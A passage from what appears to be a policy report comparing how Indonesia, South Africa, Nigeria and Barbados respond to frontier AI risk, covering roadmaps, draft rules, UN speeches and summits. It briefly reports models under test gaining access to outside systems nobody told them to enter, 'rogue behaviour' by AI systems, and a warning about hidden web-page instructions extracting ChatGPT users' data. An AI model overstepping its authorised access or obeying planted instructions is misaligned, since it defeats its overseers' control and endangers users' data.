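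In December 2023, the communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics, Indonesia's first domestic AI document after the Bletchley summit. The ministry asked companies and public bodies to respect values such as inclusion, transparency, security and data protection, but set no penalties. These were the values of ordinary data ethics, although Indonesia had accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI at Bletchley only a month earlier.

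In August 2025 the ministry, by then renamed the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi), published a much fuller plan, consisting of a white paper on a national AI roadmap and draft ethics guidelines. Seven working groups from different ministries and agencies had discussed the rules in 21 meetings over almost six weeks, with up to 350 people at a time, according to VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed*. *Indonesia Launches Public Consultation on National AI Roadmap and Ethics Guidelines* (Werner, 2025) reports that the public then sent in more than 400 formal submissions.

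The white paper is mainly a plan for growth. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia eyes sovereign AI fund to drive development, document shows* (2025) describes a 179-page document that recommends a state AI fund, managed largely by the country's new sovereign wealth fund. The government hoped the roadmap would attract foreign investors, who had already promised billions of dollars to neighbouring Malaysia. APSN (2025) reports that the plan's eight "quick win" projects include tools to monitor President Prabowo Subianto's free meals programme, and links the plan to his goal of 8% annual growth by 2029.

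Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs closes consultation on National Artificial Intelligence* lists the roadmap's seven subjects: policy, ethics, talent, infrastructure and data, research, investment, and uses of AI. The list does not include testing advanced models. Damazo-Santos (2025) reports that the separate ethics draft introduced governance structures and safeguards against risk. Published accounts of the two drafts do not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

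Officials that year discussed harms closer to everyday life. In September 2025 deputy minister Nezar Patria warned that people were forming emotional attachments to AI systems, sometimes with serious consequences, and that generative AI could create lifelike people who had never existed, Antara reported. Fraudsters can use these invented people, but neither problem requires a frontier model.

Komdigi and the British government produced a joint report on AI policy in Indonesia, which VOI's *Komdigi Launches AI Policy Dialogue Country Report* describes as the foundation for the roadmap. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and ran the best-known safety institute, so if concern about frontier risk spread easily through official contacts, this work would have been a likely route. Little of that concern seems to have reached the roadmap. The joint report drew on discussions with Indonesian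 companies, universities and officials, who may have talked about the problems they already had.

### A regulation more than a year late

Komdigi planned to give the roadmap and the ethics rules legal force through a presidential regulation, or *perpres*, which needs the president's signature but no vote in parliament. At the end of August 2025, Patria still expected a draft in September (VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations*, 2025). The government then moved the date to 2026 (Asia News Network's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*). In May 2026 the roadmap and ethics guidelines were awaiting final approval (The Star's *Indonesia positions itself for the next wave of agentic AI*), and in July the government was still preparing the rules (CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI*). On 23 November the Russian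 trade publisher Open Systems still called the regulation a draft.

The delay has shortened the roadmap. OECD's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) gives its period as 2025–2029, but by September 2026 Patria was calling it the roadmap for 2026–2029. In Antara's *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), he says the government avoided a ten-year plan because AI was advancing so fast that officials might not be able to change the rules quickly enough. That is a sensible reason for a short plan, although a year's delay also takes up more of a short plan than a long one.

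While the draft was pending, its contents moved closer to frontier risk. In August 2026 officials said the regulation would focus on the growing risks of increasingly autonomous systems (Kurniawan, 2026). It would require human oversight and impose obligations on higher-risk uses of AI, while still promoting a domestic industry.

These obligations would depend on how an organisation uses AI, as in most of Brazil's bill. A bank, for example, might have to keep a person in charge of an agent that moves money. This could limit the damage if the agent misbehaved for any reason, but the government would not learn whether the underlying model could attack a power grid or deceive its testers. There is no sign that the draft would require foreign developers to test for such abilities.

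Officials also presented the regulation as economic policy. Harian Jogja's *Regulasi AI Disiapkan, Pemerintah Dorong Produktivitas Digital RI* (2026) reports that the government wanted the regulation to encourage productivity. Perwitasari's *Pemerintah Bakal Integrasikan AI ke Program Utama, Termasuk Program MBG* (2026) reports that the government hoped AI would raise GDP by 12% and planned to use it in its main programmes, including free meals.

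Even if Prabowo signed a presidential regulation, it could not create criminal penalties, because Indonesian law allows only statutes and regional regulations to do so. The Jakarta Post's *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), an editorial published the day before the Call for Control launched, argued that executive orders and decrees were not enough for such a consequential technology.

Some members of parliament agreed. On 17 November the House commission responsible for communications and defence proposed adding an AI bill to the 2027 legislative programme. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, said Indonesia still had no such law and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore. Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, reports that the chair of the House's legislation body would consider the proposal only if an academic paper, the study that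 normally accompanies an Indonesian bill, was ready. Otherwise the bill would go on a medium-term list.

The commission was also busy with bills on broadcasting and on cyber security and resilience. The cyber bill could matter more for frontier risk than a general AI law if it requires operators of critical infrastructure to defend themselves better.

### The block on Grok

Indonesia can act quickly against a foreign AI company. On 10 January 2026 Komdigi temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later. Communications minister Meutya Hafid called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. The ministry restored access on 1 February, conditional on compliance, after the social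 network X, which offers Grok to its users, described its measures against misuse.

Blocking Grok was a stronger measure than India's or Brazil's governments had taken against any frontier developer over its model's behaviour. It was also reasonable, since the victims were real and the company had been slow to protect them. But the harm came from an image tool, and much weaker, publicly downloadable models can produce similar pictures. Komdigi did not need to know whether Grok could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and nothing suggests that it asked. The conditions it set when it lifted the block concerned unlawful content.

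A block also works much better against this kind of harm than against frontier risk. It can reduce the number of abusive images that Indonesians make and see, but it does not affect criminals who use the same model from abroad. It also would not stop a model that had escaped its developer's control, because such a model would not depend on a licensed service in Indonesia.

The episode shows that Indonesian officials were able and willing to confront foreign developers, so neither inability nor reluctance to do so explains the country's thin record on frontier risk. They used existing rules on prohibited online content instead of waiting for the AI regulation. They could see the harm and had a simple way to respond, neither of which was true of frontier risk.

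### From deepfakes to agents

Officials' public concerns began to change in June 2026, when Meutya described a meeting with Yoshua Bengio and stressed the importance of regulation in reducing risk, according to CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bertemu 'Bapak AI' Dunia, Ini yang Dibahas* (2026). The meeting is the clearest sign of epistemic diffusion in the Indonesian record, because it put the responsible minister in direct contact with one of the best-known experts on loss of control.

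Her older concerns remained after the meeting. At an economic summit the same month, she warned that unequal access would deepen the gap between those with AI and those without. Weekly Echo's *Indonesia Presses for Common ASEAN AI Governance Framework* (2026) adds that she wanted countries to keep control of their data, which was vulnerable to cybercrime, and wanted models to understand local languages and values.

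Prabowo went further on 28 June, three days after Lula called AI a monster. Speaking to scientists in Jakarta, he compared AI with nuclear technology, which can help people or threaten civilisation, and said AI's own inventors had warned of problems for humanity. He cited reports that five million AI agents were talking to one another in chat rooms in a coded language. Antara's *Prabowo urges vigilance over nuclear and AI developments* (2026) reports that he asked professors and other experts to study what this meant for humanity.

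The story about the agents was second-hand, and agents that exchange messages are not necessarily out of control. But Prabowo asked for research, which was a more practical response than Lula's. It is unclear whether anyone received a mandate or money to do that research.

On 10 September his deputy minister, Patria, warned that agents could build their own reasoning and make decisions "without our knowing", and asked whether humans were still part of the process. *Agentic AI Bisa Ambil Keputusan Sendiri, Wamen Komdigi Nezar Ingatkan Kendali Manusia* (Prayoga, 2026) reports that he illustrated this with a more ordinary case, an agent that chooses tickets, books a hotel and pays for the trip. Buying the wrong ticket is a consumer problem, but Patria's general point also applies to far more dangerous systems, particularly when agents coordinate with one another and nobody approves each step.

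By November, Komdigi was preparing rules against attacks by AI agents and working with the national cyber agency, BSSN, to anticipate new and more dangerous attacks, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026). This is the most relevant of Indonesia's domestic projects to frontier risk, though it was still at an early stage.

Indonesia has a clear material stake in frontier AI risk. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware to disable a national data centre, which disrupted more than 200 government bodies and caused long queues at airport immigration desks. Officials admitted that most of the data had no backup. The attack shows how much damage an attacker with better tools could do, although it did not require a frontier model and there is no evidence that it prompted the rules of 2026.

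### Who sets the speed

The Indonesian government has not publicly explained why it was absent from the launch of the Call for Control, though it may have joined later. Two comments give some idea of how senior officials saw the debate.

Three days after the Call's launch, The Jakarta Post published *The real warning behind Guterres’ AI alarm* (Ruddyard, 2026), a response to the UN secretary-general's warning about AI. Febrian Ruddyard, a career diplomat who had become deputy planning minister in 2024, treated the warning as mainly about inequality. He wrote that power over AI was passing into fewer hands and that Indonesia had to choose between building its own capability and becoming a mere consumer.

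Meutya gave the closest thing to an official answer on pacing at a technology conference in Bali on 19 October. She said that President Trump wanted American companies to speed up, while some AI companies felt that progress was already too fast. She said other countries and technology companies must not set Indonesia's speed, adding, "We determine it ourselves, as a sovereign nation" (Sudrajat 2026, *Menkomdigi Ungkap Indonesia Harus Tentukan Kecepatan Pengembangan “AI” Secara Berdaulat*).

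Her principle makes sense for adoption, since Indonesia can decide how fast its hospitals introduce AI or how many data centres it allows. But pacing is about how fast capabilities grow in California or Hangzhou, which Indonesia does not control. Like India's foreign minister, Meutya answered a question about shared limits by defending national choice.

Prabowo expressed both concerns within three days in November. At a summit with Japan on 17 November, he called for the safe use of AI under "real and effective human control", as Putra (2026) reported in *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he asked for access to AI, skills and research. Antara's *Prabowo urges developing countries to play role in AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Innovation must not become another dividing wall between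 rich and poor countries." The two demands are compatible, but only the second came with a concrete next step. The following day, he told Xi Jinping that Indonesia had ratified its membership of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, the Chinese initiative that Pakistan had praised at the Security Council.

### ASEAN's guides and safety network

Indonesia could also work on safety through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), where it is the largest member. ASEAN published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in January 2025. Both are voluntary. The guide advises organisations to match the amount of human oversight to a system's risk. The supplement covers problems such as invented facts, deepfakes, copyright, privacy and bias, and recommends incident reporting, testing and alignment research. It comes closer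 to frontier safety than Indonesia's own published rules do.

Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, wanted something more permanent. On 26 October that year, the members adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists Indonesia among the ten countries that are to implement it. ASEAN's secretary-general had said the network was meant to give the region's principles on AI safety, ethics and governance an institutional basis and to support an existing plan for responsible AI (Malay Mail, *Asean set to adopt AI safety network at 47th summit in 2026*, 2025; the headline gives the wrong year for the summit).

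A regional team would suit countries like Indonesia, which could share the cost of specialists and test models in languages that American companies neglect. Singapore already has an institute that has led international tests, so its neighbours would not have to start from nothing. A company might also be more willing to open a model to one regional team than to ten ministries.

But the network's stated purpose is broad enough to cover work on ethics alone. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) notes that Malaysia, the main sponsor, counted the network among its priority economic projects for the year, so it presented safety partly as a way to build confidence in a growing market. ASEAN also decides by consensus, so any member can slow the work down. It is unclear who pays for the network, how many people work for it, or whether it had tested any model by late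 2026.

Indonesia's role in it is also hard to establish. The country adopted the declaration with the others, and in June 2026 Meutya called for a common ASEAN framework on AI. But no published account shows Indonesia contributing test tasks or researchers, as Kenya did in the international network.

### Why the signatures led to so little

Patria, deputy minister since July 2023, remained in the post after Prabowo succeeded Joko Widodo as president in October 2024. The ministry therefore still had a senior official who had been in office when Indonesia signed at Bletchley and in Seoul, so the change of government does not easily explain the gap.

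Limited capacity is a better explanation. Komdigi could make policy, and it held 21 large meetings in six weeks, but it lacked people who could test models and had many other duties. Sudrajat reports that about 2,000 villages and settlements still had no 4G connection in 2026 and that only 21% of households had fixed broadband. GovInsider's *Indonesia's AI conundrum* describes shortages of computing power and data centres, and a target of training 100,000 AI specialists a year. A ministry with this many demands on it will probably assign its few experts to projects that bring visible results.

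Investment goals also gave officials little reason to look for new duties to impose. The coordinating minister for the economy, Airlangga Hartarto, wanted the digital economy to grow from $130 billion to $300 billion and expected AI to help. In Bali, Meutya promised technology companies "predictable regulations", and another deputy minister was considering lighter rules for telecoms. Strict tests for frontier models would apply to some of the companies that Indonesia hopes will build there, such as Microsoft, which promised $1.7 billion in 2024. The government was still willing to act against some harms, as its block on Grok shows.

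BRICS membership explains less. Indonesia joined the group in January 2025, after both signatures, and the group's statements favour access and national choice, but South Africa is also a member and signed the Call for Control. Membership of the Chinese-led AI organisation is no better an explanation. *Indonesia Ratifikasi Keanggotaan di Organisasi Kerja Sama Kecerdasan Buatan Dunia* (Sudrajat, 2026) lists Kenya and South Africa among the organisation's founding members, and both countries supported the Call.

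That organisation does show what Indonesia wanted from international work on AI. Prabowo told Xi that it would let countries like Indonesia build their own technology, gain skills and research, and have "a real voice in shaping the future". He was also pleased that Indonesia had been asked to take an important position in it. The Bletchley and Seoul texts also offered a voice, but no technology or prominent post. If Indonesia signed them mainly to be included in international discussions, as the diplomatic explanation suggests, it had no need to build anything afterwards.

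### Indonesia on the five signs

| Sign | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement on the risks | Bletchley and Seoul; absent from the launch of both 2026 appeals | Yes, until 2024 |
| Names the risks at home | Speeches on agents and human control; a draft regulation on autonomous systems | Weak |
| Creates a responsible body | No safety institute; Komdigi and BSSN prepare rules on attacks by agents | No |
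| Gives it staff and money | No known budget or team for frontier risk | None found |
| Imposes duties on developers | Draft obligations tied to uses of AI; none in force | No |

The second result could improve soonest. If Prabowo signs a regulation that names the dangers of autonomous systems, Indonesia will have a binding domestic text on a subject close to loss of control. India addresses that subject only in its guidelines. The third result is the least certain, because cyber agencies seldom publish their work and BSSN may have examined AI-assisted attacks in more detail than the public record shows.

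## South Africa and Nigeria: opposite answers at the UN in 2026

Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and South Africa did not. By September 2026 their positions had reversed. President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the Call for Control on 21 September, and three days later Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Both countries are among Africa's largest economies, and neither has a frontier developer. Each had the same president at both times, so a change of leader does not explain either shift.

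The official lists confirm both sequences, but South Africa did not attend Bletchley, so its absence from that list was not a refusal to sign. Nigeria also signed in Seoul and Paris, so its change of tone came later than comparing only 2023 and 2026 suggests. The President of Finland lists Ramaphosa but no Nigerian leader among the Call's first signatories. Nigeria could still be one of the unnamed states that joined by late November.

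### South Africa's framework and its G20 year

South Africa's communications department published an AI policy framework in August 2024, a short outline of principles for growth, skills, privacy and fairness that paid particular attention to the inequality left by apartheid. Like the early strategies of India and Brazil, it treated AI mainly as a means to development.

South Africa's government had a chance to raise other concerns when it chaired the G20 in 2025. One of its three task forces dealt with AI, data governance and innovation. In their Johannesburg declaration that November, G20 leaders listed safety and human oversight among many issues, including privacy, bias and transparency, much as they had in Rio a year earlier. The main new project was AI for Africa, which aimed to expand computing power, skills and African datasets.

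The United States boycotted the summit, so American objections explain the mild wording less well than they did in New Delhi. South Africa still needed the other members, including China and India, to agree. But as host it had the most control over the agenda, and it used that control to promote access. Its public concern about frontier risk therefore probably began after November 2025.

### A safety institute in a withdrawn draft

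The first sign of a change came in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, published for comment on 10 April 2026. The draft proposed a National AI Safety Institute to "advance risk science and develop safety standards with international collaboration". It also stated that some highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) "present unpredictable risks" and would need different regulatory thresholds from ordinary systems.

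That passage is close to the idea behind the Seoul thresholds, and it predates the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July. It is very short and does not suggest where a threshold might lie. It appears in the part on research and innovation, just after advice to use more open-source tools.

They gave far more detail on other institutions. An ethics board and a regulatory authority would audit AI systems for fairness, an ombudsperson would support accountability, and an insurance "superfund" would compensate people for harms when nobody could establish who was liable. The drafters took some inspiration from the EU's AI Act but wrote that global trends only "slightly influence" the policy.

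The department had planned to finish the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, but it published the draft ten days after that year ended. Its schedule left the design of the new institutions and the search for funding to 2026/27.

The draft lasted 16 days before communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April, after the news outlet News24 found that it cited academic journals that did not exist. He conceded that the failure had damaged the policy's credibility, the government news agency SAnews reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes them to AI hallucination, in which a model invents plausible facts.

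The safety institute lost its only published basis, though none of this discredited the idea of having one. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that when the cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the presidency, said the reworked policy should establish national standards on the ethical use of AI. She did not mention advanced models in the reported remarks.

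Malatsi's new target, another draft by March 2027, became public on the day the Call was launched (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). The public can comment only after the cabinet has seen that draft (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*), so a final policy is unlikely before the second half of 2027. Members of parliament have lost patience. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in late November the officials redrafting the policy told the communications committee they had no mandate to discuss it, and that MPs were considering a dedicated AI law.

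### What Ramaphosa told BRICS

Ramaphosa moved much faster than his ministry. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September, he asked leaders to listen to the people building the most powerful AI systems. *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (SAnews, 2026) quotes him on the dangers those developers describe, including advanced cyber operations, help with biological weapons and systems that people may struggle to control. These are the three main frontier risks, and neither Lula nor Prabowo covered all three in the published accounts of their warnings that June.

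He also mentioned manipulation, mass surveillance and lost jobs. But his proposed remedies, including independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports, were unusually specific to powerful models. He compared AI with aviation, medicines, nuclear power and banking, where outside inspection is normal.

Ramaphosa said South Africa supported the call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for audits and government oversight. This is strong evidence of epistemic diffusion, because a president rarely names the source of his concern. However, the source was a company executive rather than the scientists behind the international safety report or AI safety researchers at the University of Cape Town. Amodei knows what his company's models can do, but he also has a commercial interest in what regulators decide. Ramaphosa's proposal for evaluation by an international body would reduce the need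 to rely on any executive's claims.

As the high-level week began, South Africa's ambassador to the UN, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, said that technology companies had asked for a slowdown because of "uncontrolled models and some rogue behaviour by AI systems" (Molobela, 2026, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*). He wanted the General Assembly to commit its members to a global framework. Like Ramaphosa, he used the companies' alarm to support oversight but did not ask for slower development himself.

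The Call for Control closely matched this position. It included independent evaluation and incident reporting, which Ramaphosa had requested eight days earlier, so he probably did not sign simply as a favour to Norway and Finland. The organisers may have been circulating their text before he spoke in New Delhi, so there is some doubt about who influenced whom.

In November Ramaphosa led a delegation to Silicon Valley and told its members that South Africans must not become "merely consumers of these technologies", as quoted in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Opening an investment conference there, he compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, and presented South Africa as a partner for American companies (*President Cyril Ramaphosa*). He had asked for both investment and oversight at BRICS, and the two aims are compatible. But he was now seeking business from an industry he wanted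 governments to inspect, and his own government had no rules for inspecting it.

### AI rules and critical minerals

Foreign minister Ronald Lamola delivered South Africa's statement to the General Assembly on 24 September, the same day as Shettima. In the passage that Jahangir and Hendrix selected, he did not repeat the president's list of dangers. He said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" for AI and connected this to the continent's critical minerals, which he wanted Africans to process at home.

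Lamola had argued for a better use of Africa's minerals before he linked them to AI. At an event in Johannesburg in August, he urged African countries to use their minerals to industrialise and to stop exporting them raw, according to Nkomfe (2026), in *Lamola calls for value-added critical minerals industry to drive Africa's industrialisation*. The withdrawn AI policy had also included minerals, but as a supply that South Africa's own AI industry would need. At the UN, Lamola argued that the minerals were a reason for Africa to have a say.

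The reasoning is that Africa supplies materials for the hardware, so it should not have to accept whatever rules the hardware's owners write. ABC Color's *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026) describes AI and critical minerals as strategic sectors for the continent's development and reports that Lamola also wanted more African seats on the Security Council. Executive Digest's *África do Sul reivindica para África um papel na definição das regras* (2026) also presents AI rules and minerals together.

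The minerals are a weaker bargaining tool than claimed. South Africa mines most of the world's platinum, and data centres use some platinum and ruthenium in hard drives. But gallium and germanium, two of the scarcest materials for chips, come mainly from China. Withholding African minerals would also hurt car makers and miners long before it stopped a frontier laboratory. Even a successful bargain would bring factories or a seat at negotiations, which would not by themselves make a model safer.

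Lamola's speech is consistent with the signature, but it shows that frontier risk had only a small place in South African diplomacy. SAnews' *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy* (2026) reports that he focused on inequality, debt and climate finance, and named Brazil, Norway and Spain as partners on inequality. Norway and Spain also supported the Call. These ties might have brought South Africa an early invitation, though Brazil had the same partners and was not among the first signatories.

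### Nigeria's strategy and draft law

Nigeria published a draft national AI strategy in August 2024, the same month as South Africa's framework. More than 120 experts had worked on it at a meeting in Abuja that April. The strategy's five pillars were infrastructure, a strong AI industry, wider adoption, responsible development and governance. The government had accepted at Bletchley nine months earlier that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it organised its strategy around growth.

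Nigeria's best-known technical project since then has had the same purpose. During the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the government introduced N-ATLAS, an open model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Nigeria has an obvious reason to worry about rules that restrict open models, since it has just released one for languages that large companies serve badly.

Nigerian legislators have also considered a broad digital economy bill. The late 2025 draft would give regulators power over high-risk uses of AI in fields such as finance and public administration, and require yearly impact assessments. These duties, like most of Brazil's, would apply to the use of a system. They would not require a foreign laboratory to test for dangerous capabilities. There is no clear evidence that the bill had become law by December 2026.

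Nigeria is willing to regulate technology companies. In July 2024 its consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of Nigerian users and their data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The remark about paranoia therefore can't be read as a promise to leave American companies alone.

### "Paranoia", the knife and distrust

Shettima was speaking for President Bola Tinubu. The two paragraphs on AI in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026) are more careful than the famous sentence. Tinubu accepted that people could use AI to wage war and spoke of directing it towards "humanity's advancement rather than its destruction". He did not mention frontier models, the Call or a slowdown in those paragraphs, and he did not identify anyone as paranoid.

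He gave two reasons for rejecting fear. One was that an invention's effects depend on the purpose and judgement of its user, as a knife can kill in an attacker's hands or save a life in a surgeon's.

The comparison to a knife works for many uses of AI, including fraud and medical advice. It works less well when one user can do enormous damage. Governments let almost anyone buy a knife but restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens, even though these also have good uses. The comparison fails for loss of control, because a knife cannot act on its own. In the incidents disclosed that July, models under test had gained access to outside systems that nobody had told them to enter.

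Tinubu's other reason was that much of the anxiety about AI came from "the distrust we have allowed to grow among us". He was partly right, because governments and companies that distrust one another have more reason to race and less reason to share test results. But better relations between countries would not fix a model's faulty safeguards. Distrust is also a reason to want verification, which the Call's signatories hoped a new institution could provide.

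Ramaphosa and Tinubu expected similar benefits from AI, and both mentioned health care, education and agriculture. They differed mainly over how seriously to take the warnings. Ramaphosa treated the developers' alarm as information from people who knew the systems, while Tinubu saw anxiety about AI largely as a symptom of poor relations between people and states.

### Warnings about cyberattacks

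Another part of the Nigerian address is in tension with its passage on AI. Tinubu said that "no nation, however formidable its defences, can secure itself completely" against dangers beyond its borders, and he included cyberattacks among the dangers that exploit gaps between national responses. This is close to the standard argument for international rules on frontier models. He did not apply it to AI, although attackers were already using general-purpose models.

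Nigeria's cybersecurity officials have been more specific. In December 2025 the technology agency NITDA warned the public about flaws in ChatGPT that could let attackers plant hidden instructions in web pages and extract users' data. Since 2024 Nigerian cybercrime law has required organisations to report attacks to the national computer emergency team within 72 hours. This would include an AI-assisted attack on a Nigerian bank, whatever model the attacker used.

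These officials do not openly disagree with the president. They work on the security of products that Nigerians already use, and they have issued no prominent public warning about biological weapons or loss of control. But their work shows that parts of the Nigerian state treat AI as a source of danger in a field they are responsible for and where they can see the damage.

South Africa is similarly exposed to cyberattacks. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on its National Health Laboratory Service, which runs tests for public hospitals, disrupted results for weeks. This exposure therefore does little to explain why one president signed the Call and the other spoke of paranoia.

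### The African Union offers little guidance

The African Union's July 2024 strategy is compatible with both answers. It urges members to adopt AI for development and to minimise its risks, but its main groups of risks do not include large cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. DLA Piper connects South Africa's draft policy to the union's call for national policies, and the drafters listed the strategy among the frameworks they had considered. However, the draft's passage on unpredictable models had no obvious source in the strategy. Nigeria's emphasis on farms, schools and clinics was, if anything, closer to the strategy than Ramaphosa's speech was.

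The African Union's Peace and Security Council discussed AI in June 2024 and March 2025 and wanted a common African position. Its discussions were mostly about armed conflict, terrorism and disinformation. The union seems not to have issued a statement devoted to severe risk from frontier models by December 2026. Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, supported the Call at its launch, but nobody signed for the African Union.

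Both governments also want a larger African voice, including permanent African seats on the Security Council. Tinubu asked for at least two, with the veto. South Africa sought influence partly by joining a mostly European appeal on AI, while Nigeria used its speech to invite other countries to work on AI with its young people.

### Early signatures as a guide to later policy

An early signature was neither necessary nor sufficient for support in 2026. Nigeria, which was on the Bletchley list, accepted the strongest language of the summit series but later played down the fear behind it. South Africa supported the Call without having signed any earlier text on severe risk.

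One of the eight developing members of the Group of 77 on the Bletchley list, Kenya, supported the Call at its launch. Of the group's other developing members, well over 100 countries, only South Africa did. An early signature may therefore have made later support more likely, but with only one supporter among the signatories and one among the rest, the difference could easily be chance. Norway and Finland may also have been more likely to approach governments with a record on the subject.

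Leaders' recent statements were a better guide to how these two countries would answer. Ramaphosa had described the risks and proposed remedies eight days before he signed. Nigeria's signatures were more than a year old, its officials had done little at home to follow them up, and the language used at the summits had since changed. Recent speeches do not always predict support, though. Lula called AI a monster in June but did not support the Call at its launch.

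### South Africa and Nigeria on the five signs

| Sign | South Africa | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement on the risks | **Yes, since 2026:** the Call for Control | **Yes, until 2024:** Bletchley and Seoul; absent from the launch of both 2026 appeals |
| Names the risks at home | **Weak:** "unpredictable risks" of advanced models, in a withdrawn draft | **Weak:** cybersecurity warnings about AI products |
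| Creates a responsible body | **No:** a safety institute planned only in the withdrawn draft | **No:** cyber agencies without a known mandate to test frontier models |
| Gives it staff and money | **None found** | **None found** |
| Imposes duties on developers | **No:** MPs considering an AI law | **No:** draft duties tied to high-risk uses |

South Africa and Nigeria have almost the same record at home, despite their opposite answers at the UN. South Africa's is more likely to change soon, because the team redrafting its policy has to decide whether to keep the safety institute. If the team keeps it, the cabinet could restore the plan by March 2027, but the institute would still need a budget. Malatsi, who is responsible for the policy, belongs to the Democratic Alliance, a coalition partner of President Ramaphosa's African National Congress, so Ramaphosa's views on frontier risk may not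 be decisive.

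## Barbados and the United Nations: the Bridgetown summit on AI safety

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the Barbadian capital. Barbados had signed none of the four AI summit declarations and was not on the launch list of either appeal that autumn. The UN had by then spent almost three years building forums in which every member could discuss AI. Prime Minister Mia Mottley used the summit to set out what a country that only buys AI should be able to demand from the companies that sell it.

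### How AI reached the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The American resolution used "safe" broadly, to include human rights and the digital divide. Neither resolution was about frontier risk. A government could support both without choosing between safety and access, and well over 100 countries co-sponsored each.

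That September, in the Global Digital Compact, UN members agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. A General Assembly resolution created both in August 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. The panel's 40 members serve independently of any government or company. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that in June 2026 they warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or when used by people who intend harm. Because the UN's members created the panel together, its warning is harder to dismiss as a rich-country concern than the Bletchley Declaration was.

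The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency about AI's environmental impact. Under safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. He spent longer on child safety, which is urgent but separate from frontier risk, and proposed that companies test any product a child can access.

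António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This can't be literally true, because it would leave at most 82 of the UN's 193 members with earlier experience, and about 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by then. He may have meant the smaller forums in the UN's 2024 count, which left out 118 countries. The narrower claim still matters because it means that many governments got their first real chance to discuss AI rules more than two and a half years after Bletchley.

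### Why a small island state co-hosted the summit

Mottley was already known for a similar argument about climate change. In 2022 she launched the Bridgetown Initiative, which called for cheaper finance for countries that had done little to cause climate change but suffered heavily from it. On AI, she argues that a few countries build the models while everyone else is exposed to the risks. She told the summit that small states are seldom consulted on rules they will have to live with.

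Her neighbours had similar complaints. In September the Bahamian innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, wanted global work on AI and disaster resilience to include small island states from the start. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports his warning that access to the technology would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it.

Barbados also suited the UN. It has no frontier laboratory to protect, so other developing countries had little reason to suspect it of gatekeeping when it invited them to discuss controls on powerful models. Guterres had little time left to launch a proposal because he was due to leave office at the end of December. The summit seems to have been arranged quickly, since Nationnews published *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) only about three weeks before the meeting.

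With the summit, Mottley seems to have been acting more on a possible future loss, and on a long-standing view of how small states should be treated, than on damage her officials had already measured. In early November, Joseph (2026) reported in *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* that regulators had found no measurable evidence that AI posed a systemic risk to the Barbadian financial system, but had recommended closer monitoring of how financial firms used it. The finding is only partly reassuring, because a bank that uses no AI can still be attacked by someone who does.

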